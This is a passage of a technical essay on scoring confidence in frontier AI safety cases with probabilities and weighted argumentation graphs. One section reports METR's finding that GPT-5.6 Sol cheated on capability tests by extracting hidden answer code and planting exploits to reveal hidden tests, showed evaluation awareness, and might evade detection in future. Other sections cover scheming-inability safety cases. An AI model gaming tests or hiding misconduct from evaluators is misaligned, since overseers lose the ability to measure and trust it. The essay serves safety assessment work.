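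The starting belief needs its own source. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that testing alone could never certify a commercial aircraft, because the tests would take well over 100 years even with 1,000 copies of a system running. Certifiers instead start from a prior confidence, say 95%, that the system has no critical faults, and use testing to explore the remaining 5% of doubt. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby trace this confidence to the reasons for safety in a system's design, and warn that systems using machine learning may lack the structure that could provide those reasons. An AI developer who starts h1 at 0.5 is therefore mostly following a convention, and should also report the result at 0.2. A weight of 0.5 on C is not neutral either, because if the three premises were independent and each had a probability of 0.5, all three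 would hold with a probability of 0.125.

The starting weight also depends on which claim the assessor weighs the evidence against. Learning that a card drawn from a pack is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, yet the probability that the card is red stays at one half. In the same way, a good result on E1 makes "h1, h2 and h3 all hold" more probable without bearing on h3. Bloomfield and Rushby address this by requiring evidence for every part of a joint claim, so E1 should get its weight from h1, never from C.

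The ratio of 9 depends on a1, the assumption in the statement graph that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. If they failed, a dangerous model would score low about as often as a harmless one. If the assessor reads D's weight of 0.6 as a 60% chance of that failure, the probability of a low score from a dangerous model rises from 0.1 to 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58. The ratio then falls to about 1.6, and the probability of h1 falls from 0.9 to 0.61. The assessor can put 0.61 on E1 and leave D out of the graph, or put 0.9 on E1 and let D attack it, but doing both would count the same doubt twice.

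Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use a shorter calculation that multiplies the probability of the claim, given the measurement, by the confidence in the side-claim that makes the step sound. Here that gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is below the 0.5 the assessor started from. The product leaves out the chance that h1 is true even though the test was poor. That is a cautious choice for a regulator, but it makes a badly run test look like evidence of danger.

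The inputs to all of these formulas have to come from elsewhere. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Goemans and colleagues' cyber template and concluded that experts have to provide the probabilities and practitioners the thresholds. The probabilities can be checked for consistency. Keynes's measure also equals log [P(E | h1) / P(E)], so an assessor who answers both versions and gets different results has contradicted themselves. In the example, both ratios are 1.8.

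There is one published account of outsiders trying this on an AI developer's safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, and two of them weighed the test evidence with confirmation measures. The paper reports that the exercise forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but that the numbers themselves were "not directly useful". It recommends the exercise only if time permits.

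### When nobody agrees on the measurement

Bloomfield and Rushby usually take the measurement as certain and question only what it means. That assumption is reasonable for software coverage figures, but less safe when an AI model interferes with its own test.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, where cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In other cases it put exploits in its intermediate submissions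 to reveal information about hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both Anthropic models. If a developer had set the pass mark for h3, the premise about long autonomous operation, at 40 hours (one working week), the model would pass on the first row and fail on the other two. The scoring rule for cheating would therefore decide whether h3 had support.

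Counting cheating as failure is strict on a leaderboard but lenient in an inability argument, where a lower score helps the developer. Counting it as success can overstate the model's ability, since finding a hidden answer doesn't prove that the model could have done a week of engineering. The exploits may bear more directly on h1, because finding and using flaws in a test environment is a small-scale version of the skill that E1 is meant to measure.

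Discarding the attempts distorts the sample. Bloomfield and Rushby retell the story of Abraham Wald, whose group advised the US Army Air Force on where to armour its bombers. The returning planes had the fewest bullet holes per square foot in their engines. Wald saw that planes with badly damaged engines had not come back, so the engines needed the armour. Discarded attempts are not missing at random either. Once METR removed them, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about a long horizon.

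METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In terms of the previous calculation, the judgement came almost entirely from the starting belief and very little from the test. An earlier METR evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gave an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and METR could use that range in calling the model a low-risk incremental improvement. An imprecise number can still deserve weight, but the GPT-5.6 Sol figures conflicted so much that it was unclear whether the test had measured anything.

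In the same assessment, METR reported evidence of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not show that the model scored low on purpose, and METR's finding about cheating is about scores that were too high. But a model that can recognise a test could hold back in it, so an assessor can no longer assume that the test would expose a dangerous model with the 90% probability used for E1.

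Awareness affects tests of behaviour even more than tests of ability. METR found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. It said that much less misconduct in future models could increase its concern, since those models might have learned to evade detection. A clean record is likely from a well-behaved model and also from one that hides its misconduct well, so the ratio of the two likelihoods is close to 1. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot distinguish these cases, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

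These weights also go out of date. DeepMind's argument depends on Gemini 2.5 Pro lacking either top human-level stealth or enough situational awareness. The outside reviewers noted that awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make products more useful, so the developer will be working to improve them. The reviewers also asked for a part of the case that explains what observed behaviour would make it invalid. A weight in an argument graph likewise needs a model version and a condition that cancels it.

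### Asking a panel

Some premises have no test score. The cyber template leads to claims such as "the company will take the system offline within a day of its safety claim becoming false", which is a forecast about how executives will act under commercial pressure. Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probability of such claims with the Delphi method, using copies of a language model as the experts. The copies estimate separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise over several rounds.

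Barrett and colleagues ran 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and assigned each instance one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. In each round, every instance estimated the probability of an event from 0% to 100%, and the program sent them all a summary of the answers before the next round. It stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards instances whose answers had changed least between rounds. Barrett and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, to a high 1.5 to get varied opinions. They found similar results between 1 and 1.75.

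The panel was validated on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All were posted after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have learned the answers. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus crowd and was better calibrated, even though the crowd had the advantage of forecasting on the day each question closed, sometimes more than six months after the model's data ended. The panel was somewhat more likely to be wrong on questions where its instances disagreed more (p = 0.053, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05).

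This is encouraging but modest evidence. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and a cautious forecaster can achieve that without being good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The questions also had answers that eventually became known, whereas we may never learn whether evaluators chose easier tasks under pressure.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber template. Seven got estimates between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, got 19%. The standard deviation across ten repeat runs was only 4 to 7 percentage points, which they count in the method's favour. A developer could take D's weight from such a panel, and the 0.6 in the example is close to the seven higher estimates. But those seven are so close together that they give little help in ranking the doubts. The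 repeat runs also don't show that the estimates are accurate, because 50 copies of one model share its mistakes. Barrett and colleagues suggest mixing human and model experts.

### Rating the work behind the evidence

Auditors ask whether the developer did the work properly. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro et al., 2025) presents scoring tables for automated driving systems with three separate ratings. Procedural support covers whether the developer has specified a process for meeting the claim, and implementation support covers whether the developer can demonstrate that it applied the process. The third rating covers the status of each piece of evidence, regardless of how well it supports any claim.

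The procedural rating for h1 would depend on whether the developer had a written protocol for eliciting a model's abilities, with set hours of effort and rules on tools and fine-tuning. The implementation rating would depend on logs showing that the evaluators followed it. The developer could use the evidence rating to record whether the report on E1 is final and covers the version about to go on sale. A good protocol that nobody followed and careful work without a protocol would both lose points, but the developer would need to follow the protocol in the first case and write one in the second.

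Such tables suit the conditions that Bloomfield and Rushby attach to evidence as side-claims, for example that evaluators tested the real system and that the test equipment was trustworthy. The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored badly on the trustworthiness of the test equipment. Independence is also worth recording. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but also that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

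High ratings alone do not justify a high weight. A team could follow an excellent protocol using exercises unrelated to real attacks and score well on procedure and implementation, even if a dangerous model were about as likely as a harmless one to produce the same result (a ratio near 1). Schnelle and colleagues intend their scores mainly to help a company decide what to improve, and call the approach inconclusive on its own. An assessor can use a poor rating to lower a weight or add a defeater, but needs the comparison of probabilities to justify a high weight.

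### Coverage and quality

Averaging the evaluation weights into one figure for the evidence as a whole hides missing tests. With E1 at 0.9, E2 at 0.8 and no evaluation for h3, the average over the three premises is 0.57. A developer that ran a mediocre test on every hazard, each with a weight of 0.57, would have the same average but a very different problem. Leaving h3 out raises the average to 0.85, which doesn't reflect the missing test at all.

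Coverage, the share of hazards with a test, therefore needs a separate number from quality, which is how good the tests are where they exist. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a paper on attaching visible evidence to AI-generated claims, defines rates that transfer easily. Assessors mark each claim as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or impossible to assess, and record separately when a claim has no evidence attached. Suppose they mark h2 as fully supported and h1 as partially supported, because D is open. The three main rates are then:

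- assessment coverage, the share of claims with evidence that assessors can inspect: 2 of 3;
- conditional support, the share of those claims that have full support: 1 of 2;
- claim support, the share of all claims that have full support: 1 of 3.

If the developer withdrew E1, conditional support would rise to 1 of 1, but coverage would fall to 1 of 3. Claim support, the paper's primary measure, would not change, so developers cannot raise it by withdrawing weak evidence. If the developer had tested nothing, assessors following the paper's method would report conditional support as "not estimable", because a zero would suggest that tests had been done and had gone badly.

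Counting hazards gives each one equal weight. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby instead give each hazard a share of the total risk and assess confidence within each share separately. If long autonomous operation carried half the risk in the example, coverage would be 50% instead of 67%. They also note that two hazards may need a third entry for both occurring together, which would apply to a model that hacks while running unattended. But someone has to estimate h3's share of the risk without any test results, and neither method accounts for a hazard missing from the list.

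Further tests of the same hazard can add little evidence if they share a flaw. Suppose the developer adds a second set of hacking exercises, E3, with the same prompts and tools as E1, and the model scores low again. If D holds for E1, it also holds for E3. With the earlier figures and a 60% chance of that shared failure, the first low score raises the probability of h1 from 0.5 to 0.61, and the second raises it only to 0.62. An assessor who treated the two failures as independent would get 0.71. However many exercises the developer adds with the same prompts and tools, the probability stays below 0.625.

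Under the general rule in Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report, a second piece of evidence E′ multiplies the probability of h1 by P(E′ | h1 and E) / P(E′ | E). E′ raises the probability most when it is unlikely given E alone but likely if h1 is also true. Another low score from the same evaluators is likely after the first, so it adds little. A low score from a separate team that had fine-tuned the model and given it better tools would raise the probability far more. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report shows how uncertain the combined confidence can be. Two items that each give 49% confidence in a claim give 74% together if they are independent, 49% if they remove exactly the same doubts, and 98% if they remove entirely different ones.

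If E1 and E3 are separate nodes in the graph, their shared flaw can look like extra support, depending on the rule that combines the nodes. Writing a1 into both nodes lets D attack both, but h1 still has two supporting nodes when the evidence amounts to little more than one test. Merging E1 and E3 into one node with one weight is safer until the developer has run a test with different methods.

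## Calculating strength from support and attack

Every argument in the graph now has a weight: 0.5 for C, 0.9 for E1, 0.8 for E2 and 0.6 for D. A gradual semantics calculates strengths from these weights, starting with the arguments that nothing supports or attacks. These are E2 and D, so their strengths equal their weights. D then lowers the strength of E1, and E1 and E2 determine the strength of C.

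*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) notes that most gradual semantics are modular, meaning they score each argument in two steps. Aggregation combines the strengths of the argument's supporters and attackers into one number, which is positive when support outweighs attack. Influence then moves the argument's weight up or down by an amount that depends on this number. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) introduced the term "modular" and showed that all the semantics then in the literature fit this pattern. Separating the steps helps diagnose a score that looks wrong, because the fault may lie in how the evidence was combined or in how far it moved the weight.

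### Three rules and their scores

DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) combines supporters as if each were an independent chance of establishing the claim. If their strengths are x1 to xk, their combined strength is the chance that at least one succeeds:

F = 1 − (1 − x1) × … × (1 − xk)

With no supporters, F is 0. The rule combines the attackers in the same way and subtracts, which gives p = F(supporters) − F(attackers), a number between −1 and 1. An argument with weight w then has the strength

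- w + (1 − w) × p, if p is positive;
- w + w × p, if p is zero or negative.

So p is the fraction of the distance to 1, or to 0, that the argument moves the strength. Leaving D out for now, F for the two supporters of C is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, so the strength of C is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.99.

DF-QuAD fixes a flaw in QuAD, an earlier rule for comparing rival options in a debate. QuAD scores support and attack separately and averages the two results only when an argument has both. Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues explain in *Belief Function Propagation in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* that this made QuAD too sensitive to weak attacks. In the example, QuAD also gives C a strength of 0.99. If someone then adds an objection to C with a strength of only 0.01, QuAD averages 0.99 with 0.495 and C drops to 0.74, while DF-QuAD lowers C only to 0.985. DF-QuAD dates from 2016 and is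 still in use. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses it for its main experiments.

The quadratic energy model, which Nico Potyka proposed in 2018, adds strengths, whereas DF-QuAD multiplies them. Let E be the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths, and let h = E² / (1 + E²). The strength is w + (1 − w) × h if E is positive and w − w × h if it is negative. A small imbalance leaves the strength close to the weight w, an imbalance of 1 moves it halfway to 1 or 0, and no imbalance is large enough to move it all the way. Potyka designed the model as a physical system in which all strengths change at once until they settle, which matters when arguments attack each other in a loop. For C, E is 1.7 and h is 2.89 / 3.89 = 0.743, so the strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.743 = 0.87.

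The exponent-based semantics uses the same sum, E, in a different influence function:

strength = 1 − (1 − w²) / (1 + w × b^E)

When E is 0, this formula returns w. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018) designed it in *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs* to stop one strong supporter from turning a very weak argument into a very strong one, and set b to 2. Other papers set b to e, about 2.718, and call the rule Euler-based. When b is e, b^1.7 is 5.47 and C's strength is 1 − 0.75 / 3.74 = 0.80. When b is 2, b^1.7 is 3.25 and C's strength is 1 − 0.75 / 2.62 = 0.71.

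| Graph | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Exponent, base e | Exponent, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, supported by E1 and E2 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| E1, once D attacks it | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| C, once D attacks E1 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| C, if the developer withdraws E1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

None of these scores reflects the missing test for h3, which has no node in this graph. Given the same evidence, a company that releases models scoring above 0.75 would release this one under base e and hold it back under base 2.

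### How much damage an objection can do

Under DF-QuAD, D lowers the strength of E1 from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.36. The combined support for C is then 1 − 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.872, and C has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.872 = 0.936, or about 0.94. E1 loses 60% of its strength and C about 5%, because E2 alone brings C to 0.90 and E1 can add at most 0.10. But E2 tests for biological risk, and a good result on it should not make up for a doubtful hacking test.

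The rules differ more over E1 itself. If D were certain, with a strength of 1, DF-QuAD would reduce E1 to 0, the quadratic energy model to 0.45, and the exponent-based rule with base e only to 0.86. Under the exponent-based rule, an argument's strength cannot fall below the square of its weight, so E1 would keep at least 0.81 however many objections reviewers raised.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim deliberately chose a rule that never lets an attack completely destroy an argument. They note that "Tweety is a penguin" destroys the argument that Tweety flies because it is a bird, whereas one person's preference for another Mexican restaurant is no reason to reject a friend's recommendation outright. Because the rule does not take into account what the arguments are about, it rules out complete destruction in both cases. The two call this principle optional because whether it is appropriate depends on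 the kind of argument.

D is closer to the penguin case, because E1 would deserve no weight if D were certainly true. DF-QuAD handles this correctly but then scores C wrongly, because the support from E2 masks D's effect. The exponent-based rule gives C a less extreme score, but D has almost no effect on it.

### Principles for choosing a rule

Researchers compare semantics by checking which general principles each satisfies. Amgoud and Ben-Naim list 13. Some only require a semantics to ignore irrelevant facts, such as an argument's name or arguments unconnected to it, and others concern the effect of evidence. The table shows six principles that matter for a safety case, including duality and open-mindedness, which come from later work.

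| Principle | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Exponent-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability: an argument with no supporters or attackers keeps its weight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement: a stronger attacker never helps, and a stronger supporter never hurts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict reinforcement: a stronger attacker always hurts an argument that has any strength left | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duality: support and attack have mirror-image effects | Yes | Yes | No |
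| Open-mindedness: enough evidence can bring a strength as close as one likes to 0 or 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Inertia: one new supporter closes at most half the gap to 1 | No | No | Base 2 only |

*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) similarly distinguishes DF-QuAD from quadratic energy by strict monotonicity. The entry for quadratic energy under inertia follows from the example, where adding E1 to E2 raises C from 0.70 to 0.87, closing 58% of the gap.

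Rules that share most of these principles can still produce very different scores, because the principles mostly determine whether evidence raises or lowers a score and place few limits on how much. A rule that moved every weight a thousandth as far as DF-QuAD does would still satisfy stability and reinforcement.

*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* illustrates this with a debate about AI and jobs. A claim with weight 0.5 has one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.19, quadratic energy 0.37 and the Euler-based rule 0.41. The paper also reports 0.62 for a fourth rule, modelled on neural networks, and concludes that semantics can even give opposite results. But its formula for that rule gives 0.35, so in this debate all four rules lower the claim's strength and differ only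 in how much.

All three rules in the table also satisfy strict Franklin, the principle that a supporter and an attacker of equal strength cancel out. That suits a decision with several criteria, where a good price can make up for a poor location, but it can produce bad results in a safety case. For example, demonstration B, in which a researcher showed the model breaking into a replica of a water company's network, could attack C with a strength of 0.8 while D is out of the graph. E2 also has a strength of 0.8, so the rules that add strengths score C as if both were absent. C then has a strength of 0.72 under quadratic energy, 0.66 with base e and 0.59 under DF-QuAD. All three are above C's starting strength of 0.5, although there is strong evidence that one of its necessary premises is false.

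Amgoud and Ben-Naim explain why attack might deserve priority over support. They compare an argument to a chain of premises, a link and a conclusion, where breaking one part damages the whole but strengthening one part may not help much. Their rule still treats attack and support equally, because their graphs contain no information about an argument's parts.

### Saturation

The DF-QuAD score for C is close to 1 partly because F approaches 1 quickly as arguments are added. Ten evaluations with a weight of only 0.3 each would have a combined strength of 0.97 and take C to 0.99. The quadratic energy model would give C 0.95. A developer could therefore get a high score by running many poor tests, especially if the graph has separate nodes for tests that share a flaw.

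Saturation also hides the effect of the starting weight. If an assessor gives C a weight of only 0.125, because it rests on three independent premises at 0.5, DF-QuAD still raises it to 0.98 with E1 and E2 as supporters. Quadratic energy would give 0.78, and the exponent-based rule would give 0.42 with base e and 0.30 with base 2. Amgoud and Ben-Naim call such a large rise the big jump problem, and give the example of an argument that one strong supporter raises from 0.1 to 0.991. They introduced inertia to prevent it. The exponent-based rule loses this protection with base e, because one supporter can close almost 63% of the gap when an argument already has a lot of support.

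If even one supporter has strength 1, F equals 1 for the supporting side. Attackers can then at most cancel the support, so no amount of evidence against the claim can push its strength below its weight. DF-QuAD therefore fails open-mindedness, and an assessor who uses it should never give an evaluation a weight of exactly 1.

Rules that add strengths have a different weakness, because they keep only the difference between total support and total attack. If all arguments have equal strength, quadratic energy gives the same low score to a claim with two attackers and no supporters as to a claim with 1,002 attackers and 1,000 supporters. The second claim is almost evenly contested, but its score doesn't reflect that.

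### Objections that attack each other

In a graph without loops, every rule above gives one answer after a single pass from the bottom to the top. Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that all well-behaved modular semantics converge on such graphs. But a dispute can create a loop. For example, the developer might answer D with the reply R, that a second team reran the exercises with better tools. If someone then uses D to dispute R, each argument's strength depends on the other's.

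With weights of 0.6 on D and 0.7 on R, DF-QuAD still converges, giving strengths of 0.31 for D, 0.48 for R and 0.62 for E1. If both weights are 1, D and R alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Both start at 1, so each reduces the other to 0, and with no effective attacker left, both return to 1.

Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that no semantics that adds strengths converges for every graph, which rules out a general guarantee for quadratic energy and the exponent-based rule. In *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, Potyka (2018) found a trade-off between such guarantees and a rule's ability to move strengths away from the initial weights. He avoids this trade-off by letting strengths change continuously instead of in discrete steps. In the example with two weights of 1, D and R then gradually weaken each other and stop at 0.5 each.

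An assessor should at least check that the calculation has settled before reporting a score. The software may stop after a fixed number of steps, and in the oscillating case D could then be either 0 or 1. Loops are also a useful sign that the developer and the reviewers have not resolved a disagreement.

### Rules from 2025 and 2026

*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* proposes two rules to fix the faults above. Both multiply the difference between support and attack by the size of that difference divided by the amount of evidence, so a large, closely balanced debate no longer looks one-sided. For a claim with weight 1, seven attackers and five supporters, all with strength 1, quadratic energy gives a strength of 0.2. The modified version gives 0.75 if the user measures the amount of evidence by the stronger side, or 0.9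 if the user counts both sides together.

This correction does not change C's strength under the modified quadratic energy rule, which stays at 0.87, because all of C's direct evidence is on one side and the ratio is therefore 1. The other proposal, which adds the evidence to a rescaled weight and cuts off the result at the ends of the scale, gives C a strength of exactly 1, with or without D. Halving γ, the setting that controls how much the evidence counts, from 1 to 0.5 would lower C's strength to 0.93 without D, but the assessor would need to justify that choice.

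The two rules satisfy all 12 principles that the paper checks, more than DF-QuAD or the Euler-based rule, but one of them gives the maximum score to a case with an untested hazard. Satisfying more principles therefore does not make a rule more suitable for safety cases. When arguments form loops, the new rules are not guaranteed in general to settle on final strengths, but they did so on at least 95% of test graphs with between 100 and 3,000 arguments.

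*On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* changes the graph so that several assumptions can jointly support or attack something, as when bad weather and absent friends together make a picnic a bad idea. In its experiments on artificial frameworks, the new semantics converged in 90% of scenarios, compared with about 70% for the usual method of translating everything into a QBAF first. Joint arrows are closer to what C needs than two separate supporters. Rago and colleagues pursue the same aim with statement graphs.

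Adding weights to the arrows is a smaller change. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives versions of DF-QuAD and quadratic energy that multiply an argument's strength by the weight of its arrow before applying it to the argument the arrow points to. If the developer cites E1 as weak evidence for a second claim, an arrow weight of 0.2 could express that without lowering E1's strength everywhere.

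### Comparing the rules with human judgement

If the principles cannot settle which rule to use, agreement with human judgement might. Researchers have mostly tested whether people follow the principles. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, randomly assigned 96 participants to read arguments as text alone or as text with a graph. They tested four principles, including maximality (an unattacked argument keeps its full weight) and void precedence (an unattacked argument ranks above an attacked one). Compliance varied widely between principles, and was higher and more consistent in the group with the graph.

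Teovanović, Vesic and Yun (2025) followed this up in *Human Compliance with Computational Argumentation Principles*. Graphs again increased compliance, but not with the principles this study added, such as simple reinstatement, which concerns arguments whose attackers have been defeated. Participants who were given no graph did better when they drew one, and a short tutorial improved performance on several principles. Safety reviewers might therefore benefit from drawing the graph before they judge a case. But if people need a diagram or a lesson to follow a principle, their compliance is weak evidence that the principle describes ordinary reasoning.

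An earlier experiment, *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), asked people to judge arguments in dialogues. Its results are evidence for modelling support as well as attack, which favours a QBAF over Dung's framework. None of these experiments can show whether C should score 0.99 or 0.80, because the rules behind both numbers share the principles in question.

Pireaud, David and colleagues (2026) tested calculated strengths more directly in *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*. They used 600 debates in which each participant was a person or GPT-4. Participants rated their agreement with the topic from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. A language model turned each debate into a graph, and the rating before the debate became the weight of the topic. The researchers then used the semantics to predict whether the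 participant had moved between disagreeing, being neutral and agreeing.

Always guessing "no change" was right for 61.1% of the test debates, and the best fixed rule was right for 64.4%. Rules with parameters trained on other debates from the set reached 72.2%. The fixed rules did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the direction or the size of the change.

The improvement from training is smaller than it looks. The test set was 15% of the 600 debates, or about 90, so the gap between 61.1% and 72.2% is about ten debates, and 72.2% is the best result among several hundred configurations. All the fixed rules also used the Euler-based influence function, so the experiment did not test DF-QuAD or quadratic energy in their standard forms. The graphs were uncertain too, because two trained annotators agreed only moderately on which statements support or attack which others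 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the best language model agreed with them less (0.44).

Predicting how persuasive people find an argument is also a doubtful goal for scoring safety cases. A reviewer who is easily persuaded by a weak case contributes to what engineers call paper safety, and a scoring rule that closely matched this reviewer's judgments would repeat the mistake. Comparing scores with what happened after release would be a better test, but it requires a record of scored cases, which does not yet exist for AI.

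### Finding which argument drives a score

A score of 0.94 is more useful if the assessor knows where it comes from. Contribution measures answer this by assigning each argument a share of the effect on a chosen claim. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024) analyses measures for single arguments, and Naudot, Brännström and colleagues (2026), in *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles*, extend them to groups. Three measures are common:

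- Removal compares the claim's strength with and without the argument.
- The Shapley value is the average change when the argument joins the graph, over every order in which the arguments could arrive.
- The gradient is the rate at which the claim's strength changes when the argument's weight changes slightly.

The table applies them to C under DF-QuAD, with D in the graph and C at 0.936.

| Argument | Removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
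|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | +0.036 | +0.207 | +0.04 |
| E2 | +0.256 | +0.292 | +0.32 |
| D | −0.054 | −0.063 | −0.09 |

E2 has the largest effect on the score by all three measures, but they differ on how much E1 matters. Removing E1 barely changes the score, because E2 has already saturated the support for C. E1's Shapley value is larger because it includes the orders in which E1 is added before E2. Only the Shapley values add up to the full rise from 0.5 to 0.936. The gradient is the most practical measure for a developer with limited time, and it shows that a small improvement to E2 raises C eight times as much as the same improvement to E1. Prioritizing E2 on that basis would be bad for safety, since the hacking test is the one with an open objection.

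Measuring the contribution of one argument at a time can also be misleading when arguments back each other up. Removing E1 lowers C by 0.036 and removing E2 lowers it by 0.256, but removing both lowers it by 0.436, more than the two separate drops combined. Naudot and colleagues give an example under quadratic energy in which each of two arguments lowers a claim's strength but the pair together raises it. An assessor who wants to know how much a case depends on one team's evaluations should therefore remove all of them at once.

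A developer may want to know why a safety case that passed last month fails now. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, look for the smallest set of changes that explains why two arguments have swapped places in a ranking. An assessor can apply this method to a release threshold by adding the threshold as an isolated argument, T, which keeps its weight because nothing supports or attacks it.

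Suppose the threshold T is 0.95. Last month C had a strength of 0.99. Since then a reviewer has raised D, and the assessor has cut the weight of E2 from 0.8 to 0.7, so C is now at 0.90. D alone would have lowered C to 0.94, so it is a sufficient explanation for C falling below the threshold. It is also a counterfactual explanation, because undoing D while keeping the cut to E2 would bring C back above the threshold, to 0.985. Here D is a necessary explanation as well, because C would not have fallen below the threshold without it. Kampik and colleagues demonstrate the method on small theoretical examples because they see no real applications yet on which to evaluate it.

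Other methods search for the change that would produce a desired score. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) describes an algorithm that adjusts a graph step by step until a chosen claim reaches a target strength. It needed 1.014 attempts on average under DF-QuAD, and slightly fewer under quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule. A reviewer could use this kind of search to find the smallest change that would make a case fail. A developer could also use it to find the easiest way to reach a passing score, so a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind any changed weight.

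Under DF-QuAD, such a search would also find that no weight on D can bring C below 0.90, because E2 alone keeps C at least that high. A company with a threshold of 0.90 would then release the model even if its hacking evaluation were worthless. Neither the search nor the contribution measures can flag h3, because they only assess arguments in the graph.

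## Calculating confidence with probabilities

The gradual semantics above add up reasons for C, so the missing test for h3 never affects the score. Safety engineers more often give each claim a probability, which they call confidence, and pass these probabilities up the argument from the premises to the top claim. Because C needs all of h1, h2 and h3, a good result on biological risk cannot make up for a bad one on hacking.

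The probability measures confidence that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the 95% confidence that listeners can have in a forecast of sun when the forecaster has been right 19 times out of 20. Confidence of 0.36 in C would mean a 36% degree of belief that the risk of release is acceptable, not a 64% chance of disaster.

### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Suppose C is true exactly when all three premises are true. The chain rule of probability then gives

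P(C) = P(h1) × P(h2 | h1) × P(h3 | h1 and h2)

If the premises are independent, learning that h1 is true tells the assessor nothing about h2 or h3. The conditional probabilities then equal the plain ones, which gives the product rule:

P(C) = P(h1) × P(h2) × P(h3)

The sum of doubts starts from the ways C could be false. Doubt in a claim is 1 minus its probability. C is false if at least one premise is false, and the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their chances, since the sum counts any overlap more than once. Therefore

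P(C) ≥ 1 − [doubt(h1) + doubt(h2) + doubt(h3)]

If the doubts add up to more than 1, the lower bound is 0.

The product rule assumes that the premises are independent. The sum of doubts is an upper bound that holds without this assumption, as Bloomfield and Rushby note. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that both methods assume independence. They write that the doubt in C equals the sum when the separate doubts are independent, but it equals the sum only when no two premises can be false together. For instance, independent doubts of 0.1 and 0.2 give a 0.28 chance that at least one premise is false, not 0.30.

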